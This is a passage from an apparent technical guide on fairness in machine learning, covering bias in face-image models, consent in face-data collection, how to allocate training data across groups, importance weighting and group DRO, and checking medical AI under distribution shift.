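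Jalal and colleagues then trained an image generator on cat and dog images, 80% of them dogs, and used both methods with it. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs and only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. Posterior Sampling got similar numbers of each wrong, 70 cats and 59 dogs, but that was 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs. When they trained the generator on equal numbers of cats and dogs, PULSE's error rates were similar, at 32% for cats and 36% for dogs. Posterior Sampling reduced the gap in error rates caused by unbalanced data, but the rates came close only with balanced data.

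LeCun was therefore right that the training data contributed to PULSE's errors and that balancing data can help a great deal. But the evidence goes against treating data as the main cause in general, because the method determines how much an imbalance matters. Gebru's claim was broader than his because it was about harm, and a system can harm a group even when its data are complete and accurate.

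In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks. The list of names was complete and correct, so better data would not have helped. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. People who chose the data may still be responsible for a gap that began there, and a gap can begin in the algorithm without anyone having acted badly.

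### Deciding whether to collect more data

If the tests suggest that more cases would help, the builders still have to obtain them. Two companies got into trouble in 2019 over how they obtained data to make face recognition fairer.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of nearly a million photographs from Flickr with notes on each person's appearance. *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the site Exposing.ai, says that IBM wanted to counter collections dominated by light-skinned men. The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. But Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that many photographers had never imagined this use, and that the people in the pictures had not consented. IBM replied that the collection was for research, not commercial use. It also promised to remove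 pictures on request, according to Fortune (2019), but NBC News found removal almost impossible because photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures. A photographer later led a class action against the company.

Google asked people for permission to scan their faces, but contractors said they obtained it deceptively. Workers from the staffing firm Randstad offered $5 gift cards for face scans and sought out people with darker skin. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019), the workers called the scan a "selfie game" or a survey and pressed people to sign a form without reading it. One former contractor said workers were told to approach homeless people because they were least likely to talk to the media. Google suspended the programme after the city of Atlanta complained, according to The Next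 Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019). Google said the scans were for the Pixel 4 phone's face unlock feature, and that it wanted the feature to protect as wide a range of people as possible.

A licence to use a photo covers the photographer's rights but not the consent of the people in it, and a signature on an unread form is weak evidence of consent. Dataset builders need to tell people what the data are for, pay them fairly and give them a workable way to withdraw. Sony's FHIBE dataset showed that this is possible, though expensive.

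Some critics oppose such collection even with proper consent. Malkia Devich Cyril, then executive director of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, accepted that face recognition misidentifies Black and brown people more often. But in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*, Devich Cyril says "it should be no one's goal to make the technology easier to use" against them, given the bias in criminal justice and counter-terrorism. On this view, errors are one of the few limits on surveillance, and people who contribute their faces help to remove that limit.

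One argument for collecting more data from a group is that leaving people out does not keep the technology away from them. British police searched custody photographs with an algorithm that produced far more false matches for Black women than for white women, and the women affected had no say in it. Better data might have spared some of them. This argument is strong when a system is already in use and unlikely to be withdrawn. It is weaker when a system has not been deployed, because higher accuracy may persuade a police force to buy it. It also depends on how the system is used, since a phone's owner benefits when it recognises her face, but a person the police are watching may not.

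Opponents of a system have a reason to support a test set, because a few hundred volunteers can be enough to show that the system fails a group, and that result can support a ban as easily as an improvement. Training data usually require many more people and directly improve the system. A contributor could therefore reasonably agree to one and refuse the other, so builders who ask for face images should say which they are collecting.

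### Synthetic data

Synthetic data, meaning cases that a computer generates, still raise the question of consent because the generator learns from real people's data. The generator also tends to underrepresent the same groups as its training data. In the analysis that *PULSE* cites, only 3.4% of StyleGAN's faces appeared Indian. At that rate, a builder would have to generate and sort about 29,000 faces to get 1,000 that appeared Indian, and those might vary little if the generator was trained on few Indian people.

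Balancing the generator's training data does not guarantee a balanced output. Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave three of the methods they studied pictures so blurred that they contained no useful information about race. After training on balanced data, Posterior Sampling and DDRM produced similar numbers of faces in most racial categories but far too few Black faces. The classifier labelled almost all of PULSE's faces Southeast Asian or Latino.

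Physics-based simulations do not need examples from the missing group, but they can give the wrong size for an effect. For instance, the oximeter simulation by Chan and colleagues greatly exaggerated the error on dark skin, so a manufacturer that used it to calibrate a device would overcorrect.

Synthetic cases are most promising when they vary something that the builders understand well. If a dataset has plenty of faces from a group but few in poor light, darkening real photographs is easy and fairly realistic. If the group itself is missing, generated faces are a poor substitute for recruiting people. The builders can train the system with and without the synthetic cases and compare the group's error on real ones. They should keep synthetic cases out of the test set, because the generator may leave out people the system handles poorly and so inflate its score.

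## Choosing the mix of training data

Builders collecting more training data must choose how to divide it among groups. They could match the target population or include equal numbers from each group. The mix with the lowest average error often lies between these two, but some systems work about equally well with almost any mix.

### A formula for the best allocation

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) extend the learning curve that Chen and colleagues fitted, by adding a term for data from other groups. A group's error is then roughly

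error = *σ*² × *n*^(−*p*) + *τ*² × *N*^(−*q*) + *δ*

Here *n* is the number of training cases from the group and *N* is the number from all groups. The *σ* term is the error that only the group's own cases can remove, and the *τ* term is the error that cases from any group can remove. A speech recognition program, for example, can learn most vocabulary from any speaker but may need speakers with a particular accent to learn that accent. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly each term shrinks as cases are added, and *δ* is the error that remains however many are added. If the builders train a separate model for each group, *τ* is zero. If the groups do not differ in any way that affects the task, *σ* is zero and the allocation of cases among groups does not matter.

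Suppose the budget fixes *N*. Write *γ* for a group's share of the target population and *a* for its share of the dataset. The *τ* term and the floor are the same for every mix, so the mix with the lowest average error is the one that minimises

*γ*₁*σ*₁² × *a*₁^(−*p*) + *γ*₂*σ*₂² × *a*₂^(−*p*) + …

The dataset shares must add up to 1, so a larger share for one group means a smaller share for another. At the best mix, swapping a case from one group for a case from another cannot lower the average error. One more case must therefore be worth the same whichever group it comes from. Its value is proportional to *γσ*² × *a*^(−(*p* + 1)), and setting this equal for all groups gives

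*a* = (*γσ*²)^(1/(*p* + 1)) ÷ the sum of (*γσ*²)^(1/(*p* + 1)) over all groups

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, *σ* is the same for everyone and *p* is 1. The power is then one half, so each group's best share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.316 and 0.949, so the smaller group's best share is 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949), or 25%. The table gives the errors for a dataset of 1,000 cases, with *σ*² = 10 and the other terms set to zero.

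| Small group's share of the data | Error, small group | Error, large group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 25% | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Raising the small group's share of the training data from 10% to 25% cuts its error by more than half and raises the large group's error by about 0.002. Each group's error falls more slowly as its cases accumulate, so a 101st case from the small group lowers the average error about nine times as much as a 901st case from the large one. In this example, dividing the data equally gives the same average error as dividing it proportionally, but equal division gives the lowest worst-group error.

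Rolf and colleagues prove that if *σ* is equal across groups, any group whose population share is no larger than an equal split should get at least that share of the best mix. A builder who cares only about the average therefore has no reason to let small groups be scarcer in the data than in the population. But the best share depends heavily on *σ* and *p*. The small group's best share would be 40% if its *σ*² were four times the large group's, and 10% if its *σ*² were a ninth of the large group's. With equal *σ* and a *p* of 0.2, it would be only 14%.

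Dividing each group's *γσ*² by the price of one of its cases accounts for cost in the same calculation. If a case from the small group costs four times as much as any other, the group's best share falls from 25% to 14%.

Neyman's formula for surveys instead makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of its values, so with equal standard deviations a 10% group gets 10% of the sample. A survey estimates one overall average, and the variance of that estimate weights each group's variance by the square of its population share. A model's average error weights each group's error by the share itself, so a small group's error counts for more and is worth reducing further. The best mix for training a model may therefore differ from the best mix for measuring its overall error.

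### Five datasets and some unstable curves

Rolf and colleagues tried different mixes on five tasks, each with two groups.

| Task | Groups | Training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the subject of a photo moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| Whether a skin growth is malignant | Patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | 4,092 |
| Rating given in a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
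| Whether an online student earned a certificate | Secondary education at most, further education | 3,897 |
| Whether income exceeded $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

The researchers kept the number of training cases fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, repeating each step ten times. In the photo task, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. In the skin task, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. Extreme mixes did less harm in the other three tasks, although the best mix always included some of each group. Between the extremes, the average error barely changed, while the errors for each group changed considerably. Builders can therefore often include more of the group with the higher error without raising the average error much.

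When a group makes up a very small share of the training data, telling the model which group each person belongs to can increase the harm to that group. Rolf and colleagues compared models with and without this information on the student and income data, and found that such groups could fare worse with it. A likely reason is that the model then learned separate rules for these groups from very few people.

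The fitted curves followed the broad trends, but their parameters were unreliable. The estimates of *p* ranged from 0.02 to 0.54 and often differed between two groups in the same dataset, but the allocation formula assumes a single value. For fantasy reviews, the estimated floor was almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72 rating points.

In a trial on the book reviews, the researchers drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the curves, and calculated the share of history reviews that should give the lowest worst-group error in a new dataset. They repeated this with ten different pilot samples. The recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. The best shares turned out to be about 1% and 7%, respectively. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower worst-group error than equal or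 proportional division, without raising the average error. But a builder has only one pilot sample, and using it to plan a dataset eight times its size could lead to a very bad mix.

The error formula also assumes that extra data never do harm, but they did with the skin images. One of the several studies that supplied these images, SONIC, provided 7,401 of the 16,965 used for training. All of its growths were benign, and coloured dots made its pictures easy to recognise. When the researchers left SONIC out, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

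### Importance weighting

Builders who can't collect more cases can change how much each existing case counts. In importance weighting, they train the model to minimise

the sum over groups of (*γ* / *a*) × (total loss on the group's training cases)

Loss is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The weight *γ* / *a* is 1 divided by the representation ratio, so a group with 3% of the data and 12% of the population gets a weight of 4. A common variant gives every group the same total weight, whatever its share of the population.

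Weighting is most useful when a group makes up a very small share of the training data and the model is too simple to fit everyone well, because the weights then determine which groups have larger errors. However, weighting adds no information about the group. If ten people are weighted to count as a hundred, one wrong label has ten times the effect, and the result depends more on which ten people were sampled.

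Weighting can also lose its effect in large neural networks, which can often fit every training case almost perfectly. Once a case's loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 4 or by 40 makes little difference. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights affected such networks early in training but that the effect then faded. Penalizing large values inside the network restored some of the effect, but builders who did this would be controlling it through an unrelated setting, with no clear rule for choosing that setting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A small student-style project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reported the same pattern and found that weighting worked better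 with traditional models.

Weighting does not always help traditional models, though. It hardly changed the results of the random forests (large collections of simple decision trees) that Rolf and colleagues trained on the student and income data, and it increased the error of their simpler model for book reviews.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum. The builders train the model to minimise

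the largest, over all groups, of the average loss on the group's training cases

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe a practical way to do this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Take some training cases and measure the model's loss on each group.
2. Raise the weights of groups with a high loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
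3. Adjust the model, counting each case according to its group's current weight.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. The first was telling waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The second was telling blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387 showed blond men. The third was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence pairs containing words such as "never" were usually contradictions. The table compares group DRO with ordinary training and with sampling every group equally often.

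| Task | Average error: ordinary / equal / DRO | Worst-group error: ordinary / equal / DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 3.0% / 4.9% / 6.5% | 36.3% / 12.0% / 8.6% |
| Hair colour | 5.1% / 7.1% / 7.1% | 52.2% / 16.7% / 11.1% |
| Sentences | 17.2% / 18.8% / 18.6% | 33.6% / 35.2% / 22.3% |

Group DRO reduced the worst-group error in all three tasks, but the average error rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These gains depended on regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by ending the training early. With the usual settings, both ordinary training and group DRO produced hair-colour models that made almost no mistakes on the training pictures but got 58.9% of the worst group's test pictures wrong. Regularisation without group DRO did not help. A strong regularisation penalty raised the worst-group error of the ordinary bird model from 40% to 79%, because the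 model could no longer fit all the pictures and got more of the rarest ones wrong.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, but not for the people on whom the system is later used. It works badly if one group's recorded outcomes contain many mistakes. The loss on that group stays high however good the model is, so the algorithm keeps raising the group's weight, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the model may end up memorising the mistakes. Builders should therefore check a group's recorded outcomes before using group DRO to improve results for that group.

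Rolf and colleagues tried importance weighting and group DRO on their two image tasks. Group DRO lowered the groups' errors more, but both methods helped most when one group was very scarce and made little difference once the training mix was good. They are best seen as partial substitutes for cases that the builders could not get.

The bird and hair-colour results are also among the strongest evidence for balancing, since sampling groups equally cut the worst-group error by about two-thirds. But each of these groups combines an answer, such as the type of bird, with a misleading clue, such as the background. When the groups are equal in size, a watery background no longer helps predict the type of bird, so the model has to rely on the bird itself. Including equal numbers of men and women in a set of chest X-rays may not remove any such clue, so the benefit is harder to predict.

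### Groups whose share made no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much many kinds of groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin growths, online comments, and coloured pictures of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random part of the data and then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on each of 11 sets of equal size. One group's share rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share and averaged the slopes of the two groups in each pair.

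The table gives some of the estimated gains from raising a group's share from 0% to 100%, when fine-tuning could change the whole model.

| Data | How the researchers divided the cases | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Skin growths | Age | 4.9 |
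| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| Online comments | Mentions of gender | 2.3 |
| | Mentions of sexual orientation | 9.4 |

Random divisions of the same data gave "gains" of −1.0 to 0.8 points, so the chest X-ray figures for race, sex and age are close to what chance would produce. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, the chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the fine-tuning data contained no older patients or only older patients. The skin model, by contrast, was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none of them.

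A group's scarcity in the original training data did not reliably predict how much accuracy on it improved. X-rays showing support devices, such as tubes, made up only 23% of the chest data, yet changing their share in last-layer training had almost no effect on accuracy. This finding is not conclusive, because each dataset had only 10 to 22 groups and the relationship just missed statistical significance in the comments. Two other explanations held in only some of the datasets. The model's initial accuracy on a group was related to the group's improvement in the comments and the chest X-rays, but not in the skin images. An uneven split between positive and negative cases was related to improvement only in the comments.

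### The separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model's internal representations of that group's cases differ from those of other cases. A representation is the list of numbers the model computes for a case. If sick women have similar representations to sick men, and healthy women to healthy men, a rule learned from men will also work for women. If the representations are far apart, the model needs women in the training data to learn to distinguish sick women from healthy women.

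In the digits example, the model had to classify numbers as even or odd, and the researchers divided the pictures by colour (red or green) and by value (below 5, or 5 and over). Each division split the pictures in half, and the model was initially equally accurate on all the groups. Its representations separated low digits from high ones about twice as much as they separated red from green. Leaving out one colour during fine-tuning made almost no difference, but leaving out the high digits sharply reduced accuracy on them. This makes sense, because learning that 2 is even and 3 is odd doesn't help a model classify 8.

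To measure separation, the researchers use total variation distance. This is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of falling in any one region of the representation. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. They compare only cases with the same correct answer, so a difference in how common a disease is does not count as separation. Their theorem considers two models that share a fixed representation and differ only in the last layer, which each learned from a different mix of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most *ε*, then

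change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy

The proof uses the fact that the last layer divides the representation into a region for "yes" and a region for "no". A group's accuracy is the chance that one of its members lands in the correct region. If the groups are within *ε* of each other, each group's accuracy is within *ε* of the overall accuracy under each model, which accounts for the 2*ε*. With an *ε* of 0.03 and a change in overall accuracy of half a point, a group's accuracy could change by at most 6.5 points.

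The theorem proves that a group's share cannot matter much if separation is low and overall accuracy stays about the same. It does not prove that the share will matter when separation is high, or identify the best share. It assumes a fixed representation, but full training changes the representation. *ε* is also hard to estimate. The researchers compared the groups on one number of the representation at a time and averaged the results, but groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so the calculated limits are not guaranteed. In the small skin dataset, even random groups appeared well separated, so the limit was too loose to be useful.

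The experiments support the broader claim better than the theorem does. In the X-rays, skin images and comments, separation was correlated with how much a group's share mattered, including when the researchers trained whole models from scratch. When they trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty on separation, the small effect of the groups' shares disappeared. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed useful information along with the separation.

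The researchers then used the measure to predict which kinds of balancing would help. In two large models already trained on more than a million images, X-ray view and scanner type separated the images more than age, ethnicity or sex did. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner raised group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

These findings concern particular tasks and broad categories. A comparison of white and non-white patients, for example, could miss a problem that affects one non-white ethnic group. The groups' shares of the training data also had a much larger effect on models trained from scratch than on those with only the last layer retrained. Alloula and colleagues warn that others might misuse such results to avoid paying for data from marginalised groups.

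### Many good mixes

A system also may not need balanced training data when the data contain a misleading clue. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model with four groups, formed by two possible answers and a clue with two possible values. They calculated the model's accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, for 117,649 mixes of training data. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and the best tenth of the mixes all scored at least about 91.8%. In experiments with 343 mixes each of bird, car, face and comment data, many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one.

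Pan and colleagues calculate which change to the current mix would raise average accuracy fastest. This change does not always move the mix directly towards equal group sizes. In one bird dataset with four groups, repeating pictures from the small groups until all groups were equal left the worst-group error at about 63%, while repeating pictures to move towards the calculated mix reduced it to 46%. The researchers chose this starting mix because their theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Their comparison with discarding pictures from large groups is unreliable because they report a worst-group accuracy above the average for all groups, which is impossible. The method also requires an estimate of how easily a model can detect the answer and the clue, and becomes complicated when there are many attributes.

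### Adding patients from other hospitals

The experiments described so far mostly changed the mix within one collection, but in practice the extra cases often have to come from somewhere else. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with records from intensive care units at 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or only the patients from one racial group, and measured the change in accuracy for each group.

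The results varied between hospitals and between groups. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Neither a group's share of the added data nor its number of added cases predicted how much the group would gain. Choosing data from the hospital whose patients most resembled those at the target hospital was also unreliable. With one type of neural network, all three measures did predict gains for Black patients, but not for the other groups. A second dataset, with three admission departments in place of hospitals, gave similarly mixed results.

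Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. At two of the hospitals, Black patients made up less than 2% of the records, so a test set of 400 would include only six or seven of them. Changing one prediction would move the accuracy for Black patients by about 15 points. The study is good evidence that adding a group's cases from elsewhere is not a reliable remedy, but weaker evidence that the number of cases doesn't matter.

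Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in what they call mean discrepancy:

mean discrepancy = |share of the group predicted positive − share actually positive|

If 20% of a group's patients die and a model predicts death for 5%, the discrepancy is 15 percentage points. The model must be wrong about at least 15% of the group, because it missed at least that many deaths. The discrepancy can never exceed the error rate. When adding a hospital's data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This suggests that data from a hospital with a very different death rate can distort the model's predictions, even if it includes many patients from that group.

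A low discrepancy does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can predict the right number of deaths and still be wrong about which patients will die. To calculate the discrepancy, builders must also train a model with each candidate hospital's data and compare its predictions with known outcomes from the target group. They could use the same predictions and outcomes to measure accuracy for that group directly. The measure is mainly useful for diagnosing whether a source has too many or too few positive cases.

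The proposed remedy combines choosing a source with calibrating the model's scores. Calibration here means adjusting predicted probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The researchers fitted the adjustment on 200 patients kept out of training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best, middling and worst source, before and after calibration.

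| Patients | Best source: before / after | Median source: before / after | Worst source: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 / +3.4 | +0.6 / +1.5 | −4.1 / −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 / +8.7 | +1.2 / +0.1 | −3.4 / −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 / +2.8 | +0.7 / +2.2 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination generally works best and improves the worst outcomes. The figures support this for white patients. For Black patients, calibration slightly reduced the gain from the best source, and for both smaller groups it made the worst source more harmful. This may be because so few of the 200 calibration patients came from these groups. The choice of source mattered more than calibration, but the estimated gains from the best source are optimistic because the researchers used the results to identify that source. A hospital that chooses a source this way should confirm the gain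 on patients whose records it did not use to make the choice.

### Using a pilot sample

Builders should measure the value of more cases before spending most of their budget, because neither a group's scarcity nor a formula reliably predicts it. They can do so in five steps.

1. **Collect a pilot sample and a separate test set.** The pilot should come from the same places and devices as the data the builders plan to collect later. The test set needs several hundred cases per group.
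2. **Vary the shares.** Keep the total number of training cases fixed and train the system with, say, 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% from the group. Repeat each mix with different random samples, and do the same with a random division of the data to see how large a difference chance can produce. If there are too many attributes to test, start with those that most separate the cases in the model's internal representation.
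3. **Measure by group.** Record every group's error as well as the average. If the group's error hardly changes, the builders can spend the money on better labels or measurements instead. If it falls steeply, they should raise the group's share until the gain no longer justifies the cost or the harm to other groups.
4. **Collect in stages.** The allocation formula can suggest a starting point, but curves from a small pilot are unreliable for a much larger dataset. It is safer to double the dataset, repeat the measurements and then adjust the shares. A new source should go through the same comparison before it joins the training data.
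5. **Reweight only what remains.** If a group is still too scarce, the builders can try importance weighting or group DRO with regularisation, and keep whichever lowers the group's error on cases that they did not use to make the choice.

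## Checking the data against the place of use

A system can do well on its makers' test set and badly at a hospital with different patients or equipment. Some differences require only recalculating the original results, but others can't be detected until someone tests the system at that hospital.

### Four types of distribution shift

Distribution shift, a difference between a system's original data and the data it receives in use, has four main types. In the notation used to distinguish them, *A* is a patient's group, *X* is the input (such as a scan or a set of measurements) and *Y* is the true outcome. *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of an outcome for patients with a given input.

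- Changed group shares: *P*(*A*) changes, but *P*(*X*, *Y* | *A*) does not. A hospital treats more people over 80 than the one that supplied the test set, but its patients over 80 are much like those in the test set.
- Changed inputs: *P*(*X*) changes, but *P*(*Y* | *X*) does not. A clinic sees more people with high blood pressure, but any given reading carries the same risk of a stroke as before.
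- Changed outcome rates: *P*(*Y*) changes, but *P*(*X* | *Y*) does not. Collapsed lungs are more common at a trauma centre than at a general hospital, but they look the same on an X-ray.
- A changed relation between input and outcome: *P*(*Y* | *X*) itself changes. A hospital adopts a better treatment for sepsis, so patients who arrive with the same blood results are less likely to die.

Researchers call the second type covariate shift, the third label shift or prevalence shift, and the fourth concept shift. A change in outcome rates also affects *P*(*Y* | *X*), because a faint line on an X-ray is less likely to mean a collapsed lung where the condition is rare. Bayes' rule predicts that change exactly, so concept shift covers only the changes that the outcome rate doesn't explain.

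Outcome rates can differ greatly between datasets. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six public collections of chest X-rays. The share of X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung was 0.3% in a collection from Alicante in Spain, 3.4% in one from Boston and 28.4% in one from Bethesda, Maryland.

Several types of distribution shift often occur together. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new imaging device, which may produce different-looking pictures and also reach patients who are healthier or sicker than those imaged before.

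### What unlabelled data can correct

A hospital usually has plenty of unlabelled data, meaning patient records for which nobody has established the true outcome. These records are enough to correct for any one of the first three types of shift, if only that one has occurred and the hospital knows which it is.

For changed group shares, the hospital counts its patients by group and recalculates the average error with the new shares. For changed inputs, it gives more weight to the old test cases that resemble its own patients. For changed outcome rates, it can work out the new rate from the system's own answers. Suppose that a program detects 80% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. Where 20% of patients have the disease, it flags 20% of all patients. At a new hospital it flags 27.5%. If nothing but the disease rate has changed, the new rate is

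(0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 30%

The hospital can then adjust each patient's predicted risk by multiplying the patient's odds by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old, (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 63%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that this kind of correction requires only an estimate of the new disease rate, which could also come from hospital statistics, and that it works even if the hospital can't see inside the program.

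A different shift, such as a new scanner, can produce the same figures. If the scanner made the program wrongly flag 14% of healthy patients instead of 5%, the share flagged would also rise to 27.5%, with the disease rate still at 20%. A positive result would then be right 58% of the time instead of 80%. Patients' predicted risks should therefore come down, but the correction would raise them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this mistake can drastically worsen a program's risk estimates, and proposes a method for distinguishing between changed disease rates, changed images and a mixture of the two.

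No amount of unlabelled data can correct for the fourth type. After the hospital adopts its better sepsis treatment, patients arrive with the same blood results in the same proportions, but fewer of them die. Correcting for that change requires data on which patients survived.

### When the smaller group grows

The system described earlier errs on 2% of cases for 95% of people and on 12% for the other 5%, so its average error is 2.5%. A hospital where the smaller group makes up 40% of patients is considering buying it. The larger group's error stays at 2% in every row below.

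| Situation | Smaller group's share | Smaller group's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 5% | 12% | 2.5% |
| New hospital, error rates unchanged | 40% | 12% | 6.0% |
| New hospital, smaller group's error also higher | 40% | 20% | 9.2% |

If only the group shares have changed, reweighting the old test results gives the correct overall error rate, 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. If the smaller group's error rate has also risen to 20%, perhaps because the hospital's camera works poorly on dark skin, the true overall rate is 9.2%. Reweighting still gives 6%, because it uses the old 12%. The difference is 32 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than estimated, all of them in the smaller group.

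Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the original test set had 1,000 cases, only 50 came from the smaller group, and their 12% error rate comes from six mistakes. Reweighting gives those 50 cases 40% of the weight, so the margin of error grows from about 1 point to 3.6. A local test avoids both problems. With 200 labelled patients from the smaller group at the new hospital, a measured error of 20% would have a margin of about 5.5 points, small enough to rule out 12%.

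### How to check a system before and after installing it

The hospital can start with cheap checks that need no outcomes and then pay for the ones that do.

1. Compare the two populations. Set the test set's figures for age, sex, other relevant groups, disease rates and equipment beside the hospital's own. This assumes that both sides recorded the categories in the same way. In the skin data that Schrouff and colleagues used, mainly clinicians recorded the sex of the American patients, while the Colombian patients reported their own. A large share of "unknown" entries, or a group whose share jumps on the day a form changed, is a sign that the figures aren't comparable.

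2. Train a classifier to tell old data from new. Mix equal numbers of cases from the test set and the hospital, and train a program to guess where each came from. If it does no better than chance on cases it hasn't seen (an AUC of 0.5), it has found no difference in the inputs. This should be repeated within each group, because a change that affects 5% of patients can disappear in the pooled data. Relying on the result assumes that any change that matters is visible in the inputs. The assumption has failed if the classifier finds nothing but the local error rates in step 4 are still worse than expected.

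3. Reweight the test results. Count each old case according to how much it resembles the new ones, and recalculate the error for each group. This assumes that similar cases have the same error rate in both places, and that the old data include some of every kind of patient the hospital sees. Very large weights show that the second assumption is failing. Only step 4 can show that the first has failed.

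4. Label a local sample by group. Run the system on the hospital's patients without showing its answers to staff, establish the true outcomes, and count the errors in each group. The sample has to be random within each group, and the outcomes have to mean the same as they did in the test set. A warning sign is that outcomes are known mostly for patients whom doctors already suspected of being ill. Another is that two local specialists often disagree about the right answer.

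5. Monitor. Track the inputs and the share of patients flagged every week, and the errors by group whenever outcomes arrive. This assumes that outcomes do arrive, and about equally often for every group. If the share of patients with a known outcome is falling, or is much lower for one group, the error rates are no longer reliable.

The classifier in step 2 also provides the weights for step 3. If it gives an old case a probability *d* of having come from the hospital, the weight is *d* / (1 − *d*), so a case with *d* = 0.8 counts four times. This is the same importance weighting that builders use in training, but applied to a test.

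A few huge weights can make the result worthless. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 990 of 1,000 old cases have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 39. The hospital would be judging the system on the equivalent of 39 patients, so it would need local data.

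A high AUC in step 2 shows that the two datasets differ, but not that the difference causes harm. For example, X-rays from two hospitals may have different labels printed in the corner. A classifier could separate the X-rays perfectly using those labels, even if the medical program ignores them. The classifier is therefore best used to choose which cases to inspect. Someone should look at the cases it classifies most confidently and include plenty of them in the local sample.

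Monitoring results are harder to interpret once staff act on the system's predictions. If the system predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the record shows a false alarm, so a system that works well can seem to get worse. If doctors respond faster for some groups than for others, the measured errors for each group will also be distorted. The silent test in step 4 doesn't have this problem, so its results are worth keeping as a baseline.

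### Skin photographs from the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs that clinics had sent for remote diagnosis, using 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two American states. They measured accuracy as how often the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on another 1,924 American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The two test sets were similar in size, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

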